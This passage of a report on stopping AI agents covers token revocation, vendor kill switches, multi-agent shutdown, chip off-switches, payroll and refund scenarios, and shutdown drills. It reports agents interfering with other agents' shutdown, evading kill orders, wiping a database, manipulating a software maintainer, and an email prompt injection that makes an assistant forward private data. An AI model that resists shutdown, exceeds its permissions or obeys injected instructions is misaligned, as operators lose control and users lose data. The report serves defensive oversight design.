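CAE also covers only some agents. An agent often has its own account, which Microsoft calls a workload identity. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE covers these accounts only when they send requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in Microsoft's cloud services. The developer has to opt in, and CAE doesn't support managed identities, a type of account whose credentials Microsoft handles. This version of CAE therefore doesn't cover an agent that uses a workload identity to file claims in another company's expense system.

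Continuous access evaluation (CAE) has incomplete coverage for people too. Microsoft excludes guest accounts, and *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) argues that after four and a half years, Microsoft's own programs should use CAE tokens whenever possible.

### Okta's and MuleSoft's kill switches

Okta sells systems that manage logins and permissions. In a product announcement, Okta called its Universal Logout for AI Agents a kill switch and claimed that it can "instantly revoke all access tokens". In an April datasheet, Okta (2026) used the term "instant kill switch" for manual deactivation, which prevents an agent from requesting new tokens.

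According to a support article from Okta, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the server that authorises it. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but those it already has remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. In the receipts example, an administrator who followed only the three steps could leave the agent working for up to an hour.

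Suspicious behaviour doesn't yet trigger Okta's switch, though automatic triggers are planned. The support article tells customers who need a quick response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. The announcement may describe a different feature from the support article, but a customer preparing for an emergency should follow the support article and add explicit revocation to the written instructions.

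MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, puts its switch in the model proxy, the gateway between a company's agents and a model. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes two sets of rules that a company applies to each proxy. One flags suspicious activity, such as a leak of personal data. The other blocks an agent's identity after a person reviews the flags and confirms the block. MuleSoft says that the block is instant and that an operator can undo it in seconds.

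According to Axios, the product goes further, letting an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocking any credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft also claims that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". The documentation describes only blocking an agent's identity at model proxies, which cuts the agent off from the model but would not by itself revoke a password for the expense system. Axios may be describing features documented elsewhere, but neither Axios nor the documentation cites an independent test of the evasion claim.

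The documented version also depends on careful configuration. It works only on gateways that the customer runs itself, and it blocks an agent only at proxies where someone has applied the rules. The detection and blocking rules have to identify agents in the same way, or the blocking rules will not match the identity that the detection rules flag. If nobody adds a detection rule, the gateway forwards every request and flags nothing. By default, it waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and kind of problem.

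### Why several agents are harder to stop than one

Suppose the receipts agent has handed parts of its work to twelve subagents, which may be separate programs with their own tokens, running on other computers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes subagents that continue "invisibly and ungoverned" after their supervisor ends, and recommends that each agent pass an interruption down to the agents it started.

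The operator also needs a complete list of the agents, which can change while she works through it. If she lists twelve subagents and ends them one by one over ten seconds, a subagent near the end of the list has time to start another, which won't be on it. She should first block the creation of new agents, then list the existing ones and end them.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for running groups of agents that uses a similar procedure. When someone revokes an agent's authority, a central controller marks all the agents below that agent as invalid and notifies the software running them. That software stops new work, cancels or contains actions in progress depending on their effects, and reports any agent it can't reach. If this takes longer than a preset limit, people take over.

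Stopping agents one at a time becomes less reliable as the group grows. If each stop works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all twelve subagents is about 89%. For a group of 700, the number that attacked Hugging Face, the chance is below 0.1%, and on average seven would keep running. It's better to cut off something that all the agents need, such as a gateway or a shared credential. Giving each agent its own credential makes it easier to trace each agent's actions, but then revoking one credential no longer cuts off all the agents, unless the issuer can revoke the credentials as a group.

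An agent may also have permission from more than one source. Suppose an agent that checks receipts has permission from both the receipts agent and an auditor's agent. *VERA* (2026), a proposed method for revoking permissions across companies, withdraws one link between agents at a time. Withdrawing the receipts agent's link leaves the checker active, because it still has permission from the auditor's agent. This is right if the receipts agent is at fault, but if the checker is at fault, the operator has to withdraw both links.

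The checker loses its permission only when both links are withdrawn. A program that worked out the effect of each withdrawal separately and then combined the results would stop nothing. *VERA* requires the system to calculate the effect of both withdrawals together.

A revocation also takes time to spread, so a service that hasn't received it yet may accept new work from an agent that has already lost its authority elsewhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that accounts for work each service accepted before its own cut-off took effect, including work accepted during this delay.

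Queued tasks can start long after the agent has stopped. Suppose the receipts agent schedules 30 claims for midnight and an operator stops it at 5 p.m. The scheduler is a separate program, so it may still submit the claims. They will go through if the scheduler uses its own credentials, but will fail if it uses the agent's token and that token is no longer valid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a delay. A check at midnight would block the claims because the agent would no longer have permission.

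### Off-switches in chips

Large AI models usually run on accelerators, chips designed for the calculations that such models need. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each accelerator. Each block would perform a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition or directing data, and would need regular permission to continue:

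1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it returns a digitally signed licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops.

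The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip stops when permission runs out because, as Petrie explains, an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place.

Petrie faces the same trade-off as the designers of access tokens. He suggests licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work, but a chip may then keep running for days after the authoriser decides to stop it. Each licence permits a number of operations rather than hours, so the owner could make it last about twice as long by running the chip at half speed.

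Using thousands of blocks makes the switch hard to defeat, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts of the chip that the blocks control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100 accelerator. Petrie's main concern is a secret, well-funded project to unlock at least 10,000 chips.

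The signing keys are a weaker point. Anyone who stole them could license any chip that relied on them, and if every copy were destroyed, those chips would be permanently disabled. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to approve each use. He leaves open how they should decide which chips to license.

Petrie's security blocks are a proposal for future chips. He and colleagues earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, using security hardware that chips already have. The firmware version would be quicker to introduce but more vulnerable to a physical attack on a single component. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares Petrie's blocks with a proposal to put enforcement in one separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The single processor would be easier to protect physically,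 but an attacker would have only one component to defeat.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar licensing system in 2024. According to Axios, chips under this system would need valid authorisation to run. The center says that versions of this technology already exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attacks, and that countries with access to advanced AI chips would have to coordinate to include the mechanism in all of them.

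An off-switch in a chip is poorly suited to stopping a single agent. Petrie's blocks count operations but don't identify which program runs them, so withholding a licence would stop everything on the chip. The switch would be more useful against the owner of stolen or smuggled chips, because the aim there is to stop all use.

### Systems that no switch reaches

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run it. Someone who runs a copy on her own computer controls the model, the orchestrator and the server. The developer can take the file off its website, but it can't delete other people's copies and has no customer account to close. The same limits apply to stolen copies of unpublished models.

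Other people may still be able to limit what an agent built on such a copy can do. If it runs on a rented server, the cloud company can shut it down. If it runs on its owner's computer, a website can block its requests and a bank can close the account it uses. Hugging Face protected itself in this way in July 2026, but only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves. If they had been running on an unknown person's computers, no company could have stopped them.

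Petrie's security blocks could stop some of these copies, because they would halt a chip whatever model it was running. But the authoriser would first have to identify which chips to stop, and chips without the blocks would be unaffected. Many smaller open-weight models run on ordinary computers with no AI accelerator. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model from everyone therefore has to keep its weights private and secure from the start.

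## When is a halt complete, and how is it tested?

A halt is complete when people have closed, reversed or taken over what an agent left behind and made sure that nothing will restart the agent by accident. Cutting the agent off at every enforcement point is not enough, because other systems continue to process the instructions it already sent, and its unfinished work stays as it was when the agent stopped.

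### A payroll agent stopped midway

Suppose an agent pays a company's 300 employees. For each one, it sends a payment instruction to the bank, marks the employee as paid in the company's records and emails a payslip. During the run, it holds a lock on the payroll records so that no other program can change them. It has also scheduled a transfer of the month's income tax for the 15th. Partway through, a payroll clerk notices that the agent is adding a $500 bonus that everyone already received last month. An engineer shuts down the orchestrator and revokes the agent's credentials.

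By then the agent has sent 180 payment instructions. The bank has completed 120 of them and has 60 in its queue. The company's records show only 179, because the agent was stopped after sending the last instruction but before recording it. Perez observes that a clean stop must close each scheduled task and each instruction already sent, in turn.

| What remains | What someone has to do | What nobody can undo |
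|---|---|---|
| 60 payments in the bank's queue | Cancel them, or let them go and recover the bonuses later | Any payment the bank completes first |
| 120 completed payments | Ask for $500 back, or deduct it from next month's pay | Money that employees have already spent |
| One payment missing from the company's records | Compare the records with the bank's and correct them | A second payment, if someone pays the same person again first and she spends it |
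| 179 payslips | Send corrections | Employees have read the wrong figures |
| The lock on the payroll records | Take it over, then release it once the records are right | Delays to other work in the meantime |
| The tax transfer on the 15th | Cancel or correct it | Nothing, if someone remembers it in time |
| 120 employees with no pay | Pay them by another method | Bills they miss if the money is late |

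The bonuses sent so far total $90,000. Cancelling the queued payments would save $30,000 of that, but it would also hold back the ordinary pay of 60 people, so the company would have to pay 180 employees by another method instead of 120. If payday is tomorrow, the finance manager may reasonably let the queued payments go through. A person should make this decision because it depends on how the company wants to treat its staff.

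The missing record could easily cause a second error. An engineer who cancels the queue using the company's list will miss the 180th payment, and a program that resumes from that list will pay the same employee twice. Because the bank and the company keep separate records, a database can't group changes to both so that either all of them take effect or none do. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique reference that the bank will accept only once.

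The engineer should release the lock last, because otherwise the accounting program may read the half-updated records and report them as final. Many databases release a lock automatically when the program holding it disconnects, so the engineer may first have to block the accounting program. Other locks are just a note in a file, such as "payroll running", and stay in place until someone removes them.

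People and systems that depend on the agent also need something to replace it. Perez describes a scenario in which an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and their capacity returns only over days. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt businesses' workflows overnight. The payroll agent's fallback could be as simple as a file of last month's ordinary pay that a person can send to the bank.

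### Stop categories for machines and agents

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines, distinguishes three categories of stop by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the European version. A category 0 stop immediately cuts the power to the actuators, which are the motors and other parts that move the machine. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

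An agent has no motors, but it needs a running orchestrator and valid credentials in much the same way that a machine needs power.

| Category | Machine | Payroll agent | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power off at once | End the orchestrator and revoke the credentials immediately | A payment may be missing from the records, and a lock may remain |
| 1 | Controlled stop, then power off | Block new payments, finish recording the current one, hand over the lock, then revoke the credentials | The records match what the agent sent, and it can't act |
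| 2 | Controlled stop, power on | Pause the session and keep the credentials | The agent can resume on a single command |

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, engineers may use categories 0 and 1, but not category 2, to shut a machine down when there is danger. The same rule makes sense for agents. A paused agent that still has its credentials could resume after one mistaken click, so a pause suits a question about the task better than an emergency.

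The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on how much harm the agent can do during the controlled stop. If the payroll agent takes a few more seconds to finish recording a payment, the company loses at most one more $500 bonus and avoids a gap in its records. But if an agent is copying customer data to a stranger, the data it could copy in those seconds may matter more than complete records, and the operator should cut it off at once.

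A category 1 stop also needs a trustworthy component to carry it out. If the orchestrator is faulty, it shouldn't wind down the work itself. A separate program can do this and revoke the credentials at a set deadline, even if the records aren't in order. SIGTERM followed by SIGKILL works the same way.

None of the three categories guarantees the safe state that the EU AI Act requires when a high-risk system halts. A hoist that loses power, for example, may drop its load unless a brake holds it.

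### What held the train at Lac-Mégantic

At about 10:50 p.m. on 5 July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars arrived at Nantes, Quebec. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer parked it on a slope for the night, set hand brakes on the five locomotives and two other cars, and left only the lead locomotive running. That locomotive's engine powered the compressor that supplied the air brakes.

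Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train on their own, and required a test to prove it. JOIFF's *Incident Report* (2014) explains that the engineer left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test. The train stayed still, which gave the false impression that seven hand brakes were enough. The breaker failure at Salem had gone unnoticed in a similar way, because a second mechanism shut down the reactor while people believed they were checking the first.

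Later that night, the lead locomotive caught fire. Perez reports that the firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in its cab, as railway instructions directed. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada explains that with every locomotive off, the compressor no longer supplied air, and the pressure in the brakes slowly leaked away. Just before 1 a.m., the train began to roll towards Lac-Mégantic, about seven miles downhill. It derailed in the town centre at about 1:15, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

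The firefighters had good reason to shut down a burning locomotive, but its engine was also helping to keep the train in place, and there was nothing else to hold it. The findings reproduced in Elizabeth May's *Backgrounder* include that there was no additional physical defence against uncontrolled movement. Transport Canada's response concentrated on securing trains after they stop. Perez lists orders to keep intruders out of unattended locomotive cabs, to remove the handles that set the locomotives' direction, and never to leave a locomotive unattended on a main track with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

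The payroll company could make a similar mistake. Suppose the bank lets it hold queued payments for an hour at a time, and a program on the company's server keeps renewing the hold. Another engineer then shuts the server down as a precaution. The renewals stop, the hold expires and the bank pays out all 60 payments. A permission to act should expire when renewals stop, because the agent then halts, but a hold that expires this way lets the harm go ahead. Cancelling the payments is safer, because a cancellation stays in force even with every computer switched off.

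A complete halt also has to keep the agent itself from starting again, for instance when a cloud service automatically replaces a program that has stopped. The security company CrowdStrike sells an AI Kill Switch that ends an agent, blocks it from relaunching and cuts off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*.

### Who clears a restart, and on what proof?

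Aviation has a well-developed procedure for returning a halted system to service. Perez's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. After crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019. It acted within days of the second crash, on preliminary evidence and before anyone had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, so the grounding worked like a category 1 stop for a whole fleet.

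The FAA required much more evidence before it let the aircraft fly again. Replacing a part would not have fixed the problem, which lay in how a flight-control program (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) worked with a sensor and with the pilots, and in how the aircraft had gained its certification. The aircraft needed new software, new pilot training, a regulatory review and recertification before it could return to service. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, about 20 months after imposing it, and its directive listed corrections that operators had to make to every aircraft "before further flight".

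The grounding order had set no date for the fleet's return. The aircraft could fly again only after proof that the risk was gone, whether or not the accident investigators had finished. After two battery incidents in 2013, the FAA had likewise grounded the Boeing 787 until operators modified the battery system by an approved method.

It makes sense to require less evidence to stop than to restart when a mistaken stop causes delay and a mistaken restart could repeat the disaster. The balance is different when the halt itself does serious harm. Regulators can sometimes fix a system without halting it. Perez cites a recall of two million Teslas, in which an over-the-air update added alerts and restrictions to a driver-assistance feature while the cars stayed on the road.

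For the payroll agent, the person who clears the restart should be someone other than the engineer who wrote the fix or the manager whose deadline depends on it. The finance director could ask for the following:

- The engineer reruns the month's payroll on a copy of the records, with a simulated bank. The old version adds the bonus and the new one doesn't.
- The company's records match the bank's, and nothing from the old run is still waiting.
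- Every copy of the agent has the fix, including the one that pays the staff of another office.
- The kill switch has worked on the repaired version.

The agent could then pay ten people, with a clerk approving each payment, before it handles the whole payroll.

AI developers have followed parts of this sequence. In July 2026, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed in a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. It paused access during a limited internal trial, built new tests from what it had observed, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. The staged return of Claude Fable 5 was broadly similar. But OpenAI judged its own evidence, whereas Boeing had to satisfy a regulator. Perez finds that AI governance has no equivalent of the aviation procedure.

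### Why an unused switch becomes unreliable

A company may go for years without needing its kill switch, so a fault in the switch can go unnoticed until a test or an emergency reveals it. For example, the switch may use a password that has expired, or the agent may have a new tool whose account isn't on the list of accounts to disable.

Engineers who design shutdown systems for process plants use an approximation for this risk:

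average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate at which hidden faults appear and T is the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the switch is broken is zero. It then grows at a roughly constant rate, reaching λ × T just before the next test. The average over the interval is λ × T / 2, which is the chance that the switch is broken when an emergency happens at a random moment.

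Suppose one hidden fault appears every ten years, so λ is 0.1 a year. With yearly tests, the switch would fail in 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 5% of emergencies. With monthly tests, it would fail in 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.4%, because a fault could not stay hidden for as long.

The approximation works only when a fault between two tests is unlikely. If nobody tested the switch for ten years, the approximation would put the average chance that it was broken at 50%, while the exact average is about 37%. By the end of the ten years, that chance would be about 63%.

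The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault and that someone repairs it at once. Suppose the monthly test finds only 80% of faults, because it ends the orchestrator but never checks whether scheduled transfers stop. If the other 20% stay hidden until a full test five years later, they add 0.02 × 5 / 2 = 5% to the average chance of failure, for a total of about 5.3%. A partial test every month would then be slightly worse than a complete test once a year.

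Faults in an agent's kill switch are also unlikely to appear at a steady rate. A valve corrodes gradually, but a software switch often breaks when someone adds a tool, changes a credential or moves the agent to another server. A company should therefore test the switch after every change of this kind, as well as on a schedule.

### The chance that the whole chain works

Even a well-tested switch only works if somebody uses it. As another illustration, with invented figures, suppose that people or monitors detect a problem in time with probability 0.9, that someone then decides to stop the agent with probability 0.9, that the order arrives with probability 0.99, and that the enforcement point carries it out with probability 0.95. The chance that all four succeed is:

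0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.76

So the agent keeps running in about one emergency in four, even though no single link fails more than one time in ten. Each figure is the chance that a link works if the earlier links have worked. If people reach a safe state in 90% of the cases where the agent stops, the chance of a complete halt falls to about 69%.

The enforcement figure of 0.95 comes from the yearly tests in the earlier example. Monthly tests would raise it to about 0.996, which would increase the chance of stopping the agent from 76% to 80%. Keeping yearly tests but raising detection from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase that chance to 84%. On these numbers, the company gains more from a better monitor than from a better switch. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga made a similar point about CrowdStrike's product, telling Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to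 stop.

A backup switch is less useful than it seems if it shares a weakness with the main one. Two independent switches that each fail 5% of the time would fail together only 0.25% of the time. But if both need the same administrator login, neither works when the login system is down.

Each link also has to work quickly enough. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the agent runs for an hour after the activity surfaces. A payroll agent that pays one person every ten seconds would finish paying all 300 people in 50 minutes. OpenAI set these limits for its own systems, and a company with a faster-acting agent would need shorter ones or an automatic pause.

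### What companies disclose about stopping their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public survey of stop features and covers 30 widely used agents as they were at the end of 2025. It lists documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, so a company stopping its payroll agent might also shut down the agents answering its customers.

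Users also couldn't easily intervene once a browser agent such as Browser Use's or Perplexity's Comet had started a task; they had to wait until it finished. Of the 30 agents, 12 either had no usage monitoring or notified users only when they reached a usage limit, which makes it harder to notice when an agent needs to be stopped.

These figures describe only what was documented. Staufer and colleagues did not run experiments on the agents, so a documented stop may not work and an undocumented one may exist. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Safety test results were documented less often than stop buttons. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23.

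Outside testers have examined parts of the chain. Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which now have patches. That work tested detection, and published results from a drill that follows a deployed agent all the way to a safe state are much harder to find. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, gave one team the job of managing "safety drills", but that plan doesn't show how any drills went.

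More may become public if governments ask for it. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 calling for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most advanced models. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, the order also calls for ongoing independent verification that these mechanisms work.

### How to run a shutdown drill

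Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" that a company could run now. The company tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has no access to any system and is doing nothing. The article recommends running the drill on agents that are working as a team.

Some experimental evidence supports that advice. Financial Express describes a September 2026 study, *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, in which Amelie Knecht and colleagues tested whether an AI agent would interfere with the shutdown of another. Across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. These results suggest that a drill on one agent at a time could miss a problem, although rates from controlled environments don't predict what a company's own agents would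 do.

Tsipursky describes a more detailed test in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a queued message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the company withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

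For the payroll agent, the company could run this drill against a simulated bank. It should stop the agent at random moments, because a stop between two payments would never reveal the missing record. It should also keep the simulation running past the 15th to see whether the tax transfer goes out, then restart the agent to see whether anyone gets paid twice. It should test each mechanism separately, with the others switched off, so that revoking the credentials doesn't hide a failure to end the orchestrator.

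One successful drill is weak evidence that a switch works, because a switch that fails 5% of the time would still pass 95% of the time. It would pass 20 drills in a row about 36% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, a company would need 59 successful drills in a row. At one a month, that would take almost five years, but a simulation can run 59 stops in an afternoon. The live system still needs occasional drills, because the simulated bank may accept a cancellation that the real one would refuse.

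## Why is an override narrower in scope than identity and constraint controls?

Identity and constraint controls act on every request an agent makes. An override acts only after someone invokes it, and it determines only whether the activity continues.

### The three controls side by side

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle returns. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders, issues refunds and corrects the stock records. It takes about 20 actions a minute, and two of them are normally refunds. It has its own account with the shop's payment company, and it may refund up to $200 per order, and only to the card the customer used. The returns manager can stop it from her desk.

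| | Identity control | Constraint control | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it settles | Which agent is this, and for whom is it acting? | May the agent take this action? | Should this activity continue? |
| When it acts | Before an action | Before an action | After a person or a monitor triggers it |
| Actions it touches | Every action that passes through the check | Every action that passes through the check | None until someone invokes it, then everything the agent would have done next |
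| Does someone have to notice a problem? | No | No, but someone had to foresee it | Yes, unless a monitor does |
| What happens when it fails | A stranger acts as the agent, or nobody can tell which agent acted | A harmful type of action goes through every time | The agent carries on until somebody finds another way to stop it |

An override has a narrow scope but can still have a large effect. When the manager stops the agent, she also stops the correct refunds, the stock corrections and the replies to customers. A lower limit on refunds would have let most of that work continue.

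Identity and constraint controls cover every action only if something checks every action. If the payment company checks the agent's account at login and then accepts its token for an hour, the agent can act for up to an hour without another check. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, uses "excessive agency" to mean the weakness that lets an AI system do damage when its model produces a mistaken or manipulated output. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends "complete mediation", in which the receiving service validates each request against its security policy instead of leaving the model to decide what it may do.

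OWASP traces this weakness to tools with more functions than the task needs, permissions that are too wide, and freedom to take high-impact actions without approval. In its example, an assistant that only has to summarise a person's email uses a mail tool that can also send messages. An attacker emails the person a message containing instructions for the assistant, which then searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. Any one of three changes would have stopped even the first forwarded email: a tool that can only read mail, a login with read-only access, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. A person with a kill switch could at best have stopped further emails after the first was sent.

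Some failures of the three controls are also easier to notice than others. A refund limit that is too high produces no error message, because every refund below it looks normal in the records. When an override fails, someone is usually already watching the agent and can try another way to stop it.

### What 17 minutes of delay costs

One morning the returns agent begins to refund orders that nobody has sent back, and every action it takes is now one of these refunds. An accounts clerk notices after 5 minutes, the manager takes 10 minutes to decide, and her command takes 2 minutes to work. The number of wrong refunds is:

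rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to enforce) = 20 × (5 + 10 + 2) = 340

At $40 each, they cost the shop $13,600. The agent issues 100 before anyone notices, 200 while the manager decides and 40 while the command takes effect. A switch that worked instantly would prevent only the last 40, while a manager who decided in half the time would prevent 100. At this rate, the agent could issue 600 in just the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm.

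If the payment software refuses any refund for which the warehouse has not scanned the returned goods, none of the 340 refunds goes through. But someone has to think of that rule in advance. Without it, the constraint controls don't block any of the refunds, and the agent keeps issuing them until a person intervenes.

To compare the two controls over an eight-hour shift, suppose that the fault begins at the start, that the agent could issue 9,600 wrong refunds by the end, and that the shop's rules cover the fault nine times in ten. An attempt to stop the agent succeeds after 17 minutes in 76% of cases and fails for the whole shift in the rest.

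| Controls in place | Average number of wrong refunds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9,600 |
| Override only | About 2,560 |
| Rules only | 960 |
| Both | About 256 |

On these invented figures, the rules do more than the override, and would still do more if they covered the fault only three times in four. The bottom row assumes that a fault the rules miss is as easy to notice as any other. Such a fault may well be harder to notice, because people who failed to imagine it are unlikely to have set up a monitor for it.

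Some harm happens too quickly for an override to stop it. In TechInformed, Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of the access-control company Teleport, cites the case of PocketOS, in which an agent wiped a company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds. The returns agent would take three actions in that time. Only a limit already in place, such as denying the agent permission to delete backups, could have saved the database.

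### How the controls depend on each other

An override can only be as precise as the identities it works with. If the returns agent shares a login with the complaints agent and the restocking agent, the manager can't revoke its access without stopping all three. Kontsevoy writes that most organisations can track human users and system logins, but not which agent started an action or what privileges it had at the time. Anthropic had a similar problem on a much larger scale in June 2026, when it withdrew two models from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality.

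Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, favours giving each agent a separate identity from the person who launched it. In the same article, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert advises companies to list all their agents and divide them into small groups that existing cloud controls can manage. Both steps would make it easier to limit each agent and to stop the right one.

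The system also has to verify who is ordering the stop. Without that check, it may shut itself down on a stranger's order, as one agent did when the stranger used a copied display name. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch leaves the decision to an authorised administrator and records each step, according to DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*.

Revoking a credential is an override carried out through an identity control. Perez calls revoking a system's identity and authorisations a "hard stop", and taking away its permissions or tools a "soft stop". A soft stop is an override carried out through a constraint control. Either kind of override has the weaknesses of the control it uses, such as the delay before a service rejects a revoked token.

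An override also needs rules to protect it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international emergency-stop standard also known as ISO 13850, requires a stopped machine to ignore every start command until a person resets the stop by hand. The reset itself must not start the machine. CrowdStrike's block on relaunching a stopped agent is a comparable rule. An agent should also have no permission to change its own access. Otherwise, the returns agent could restore whatever the manager had just removed.

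### Approvals, spending limits and checkpoints

Some mechanisms don't fit neatly into one category. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tests a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause that waits for a person's approval and a "pattern breaker" for persistent loops, and presents them all as ways to stop or pause an agent. It helps to ask whether a mechanism allows or blocks a single action before it happens, or ends activity that has already begun. A company that counts an approval prompt as its kill switch may have no way to stop an action somebody has already approved.

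By that test, requiring a person's approval before each action is a constraint control. The person doesn't have to watch for problems, because the software shows her each action and waits for her decision. If she refuses one, the agent can carry on with others. OWASP accordingly lists human approval among the measures that prevent excessive agency.

Approving actions takes people's time. If each decision takes 15 seconds, a shop whose agent takes 20 actions a minute would need five people to approve them all. Approving only the refunds, at two a minute, would take half of one person's time. Singapore's IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user chooses. This keeps the work manageable, but most of the agent's actions go ahead without anyone checking them.

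An automatic spending limit is a constraint if the payment software blocks the refund that would exceed it but lets the agent go on answering customers. It is an automatic kill switch if reaching the limit ends the session.

In both versions, the shop has to set the limit above its normal spending. The returns agent normally refunds 2 × 60 × $40 = $4,800 an hour, so the shop might allow $8,000. If every action became a wrong $40 refund at the start of an hour, the agent would reach the limit after 200 refunds, or ten minutes. That is better than 340 refunds, but $8,000 is still a lot of money. If the agent kept to two refunds a minute but sent them to the wrong people, it would never reach the limit. OWASP lists rate limits on actions, along with logging and monitoring, as measures that "will not prevent" excessive agency but can reduce the damage and give people more time to discover it.

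Checkpoints pause an agent for review. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends them in its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which extends the US government's general framework for AI risk. A checkpoint might come after a certain period of unsupervised activity, after a certain number of calls to other software, or when the agent makes a request outside its defined scope.

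Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises these checkpoints as retrospective. An agent can search, retrieve data and delegate work to another agent within a single cycle, so it may already have made the important decisions when the review begins. It favours a gate that requires a person's authorisation before any sensitive action. The objection is fair where actions are irreversible, but for other work a checkpoint still limits how far an agent can go wrong between reviews. If the returns agent had to pause for review after every 50 actions, it could never work for more than two and a half minutes at a time.

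### Harm that every check permits

Suppose a manufacturer recalls one batch of a $40 kettle and asks buyers to throw theirs away. The shop exempts the recall from the warehouse rule, since there will be no returned kettles to scan. It then tells the agent to refund the buyers but leaves out the batch number, and the agent starts refunding everyone who ever bought that kettle.

The agent is using its own account. Each refund is far below $200 and goes to the right card, and the exemption is on record. Every identity check and rule has worked as the shop intended. The manufacturer then phones to ask why so many people are claiming, and the manager realises what has happened. She could add a rule about batch numbers, but the agent would go on issuing refunds while somebody wrote and tested it. If she stops the agent first, the shop can write and test the rule without rushing. With the rule in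 place, the same mistake won't require an override at the next recall.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, produced a more serious example of agents doing harm with the access they already had. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These included an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to manipulate a maintainer into giving approval. The agents didn't have to escape from their test environment to do this. Bhushan's explanation is that they could do more than the institute meant to authorise.

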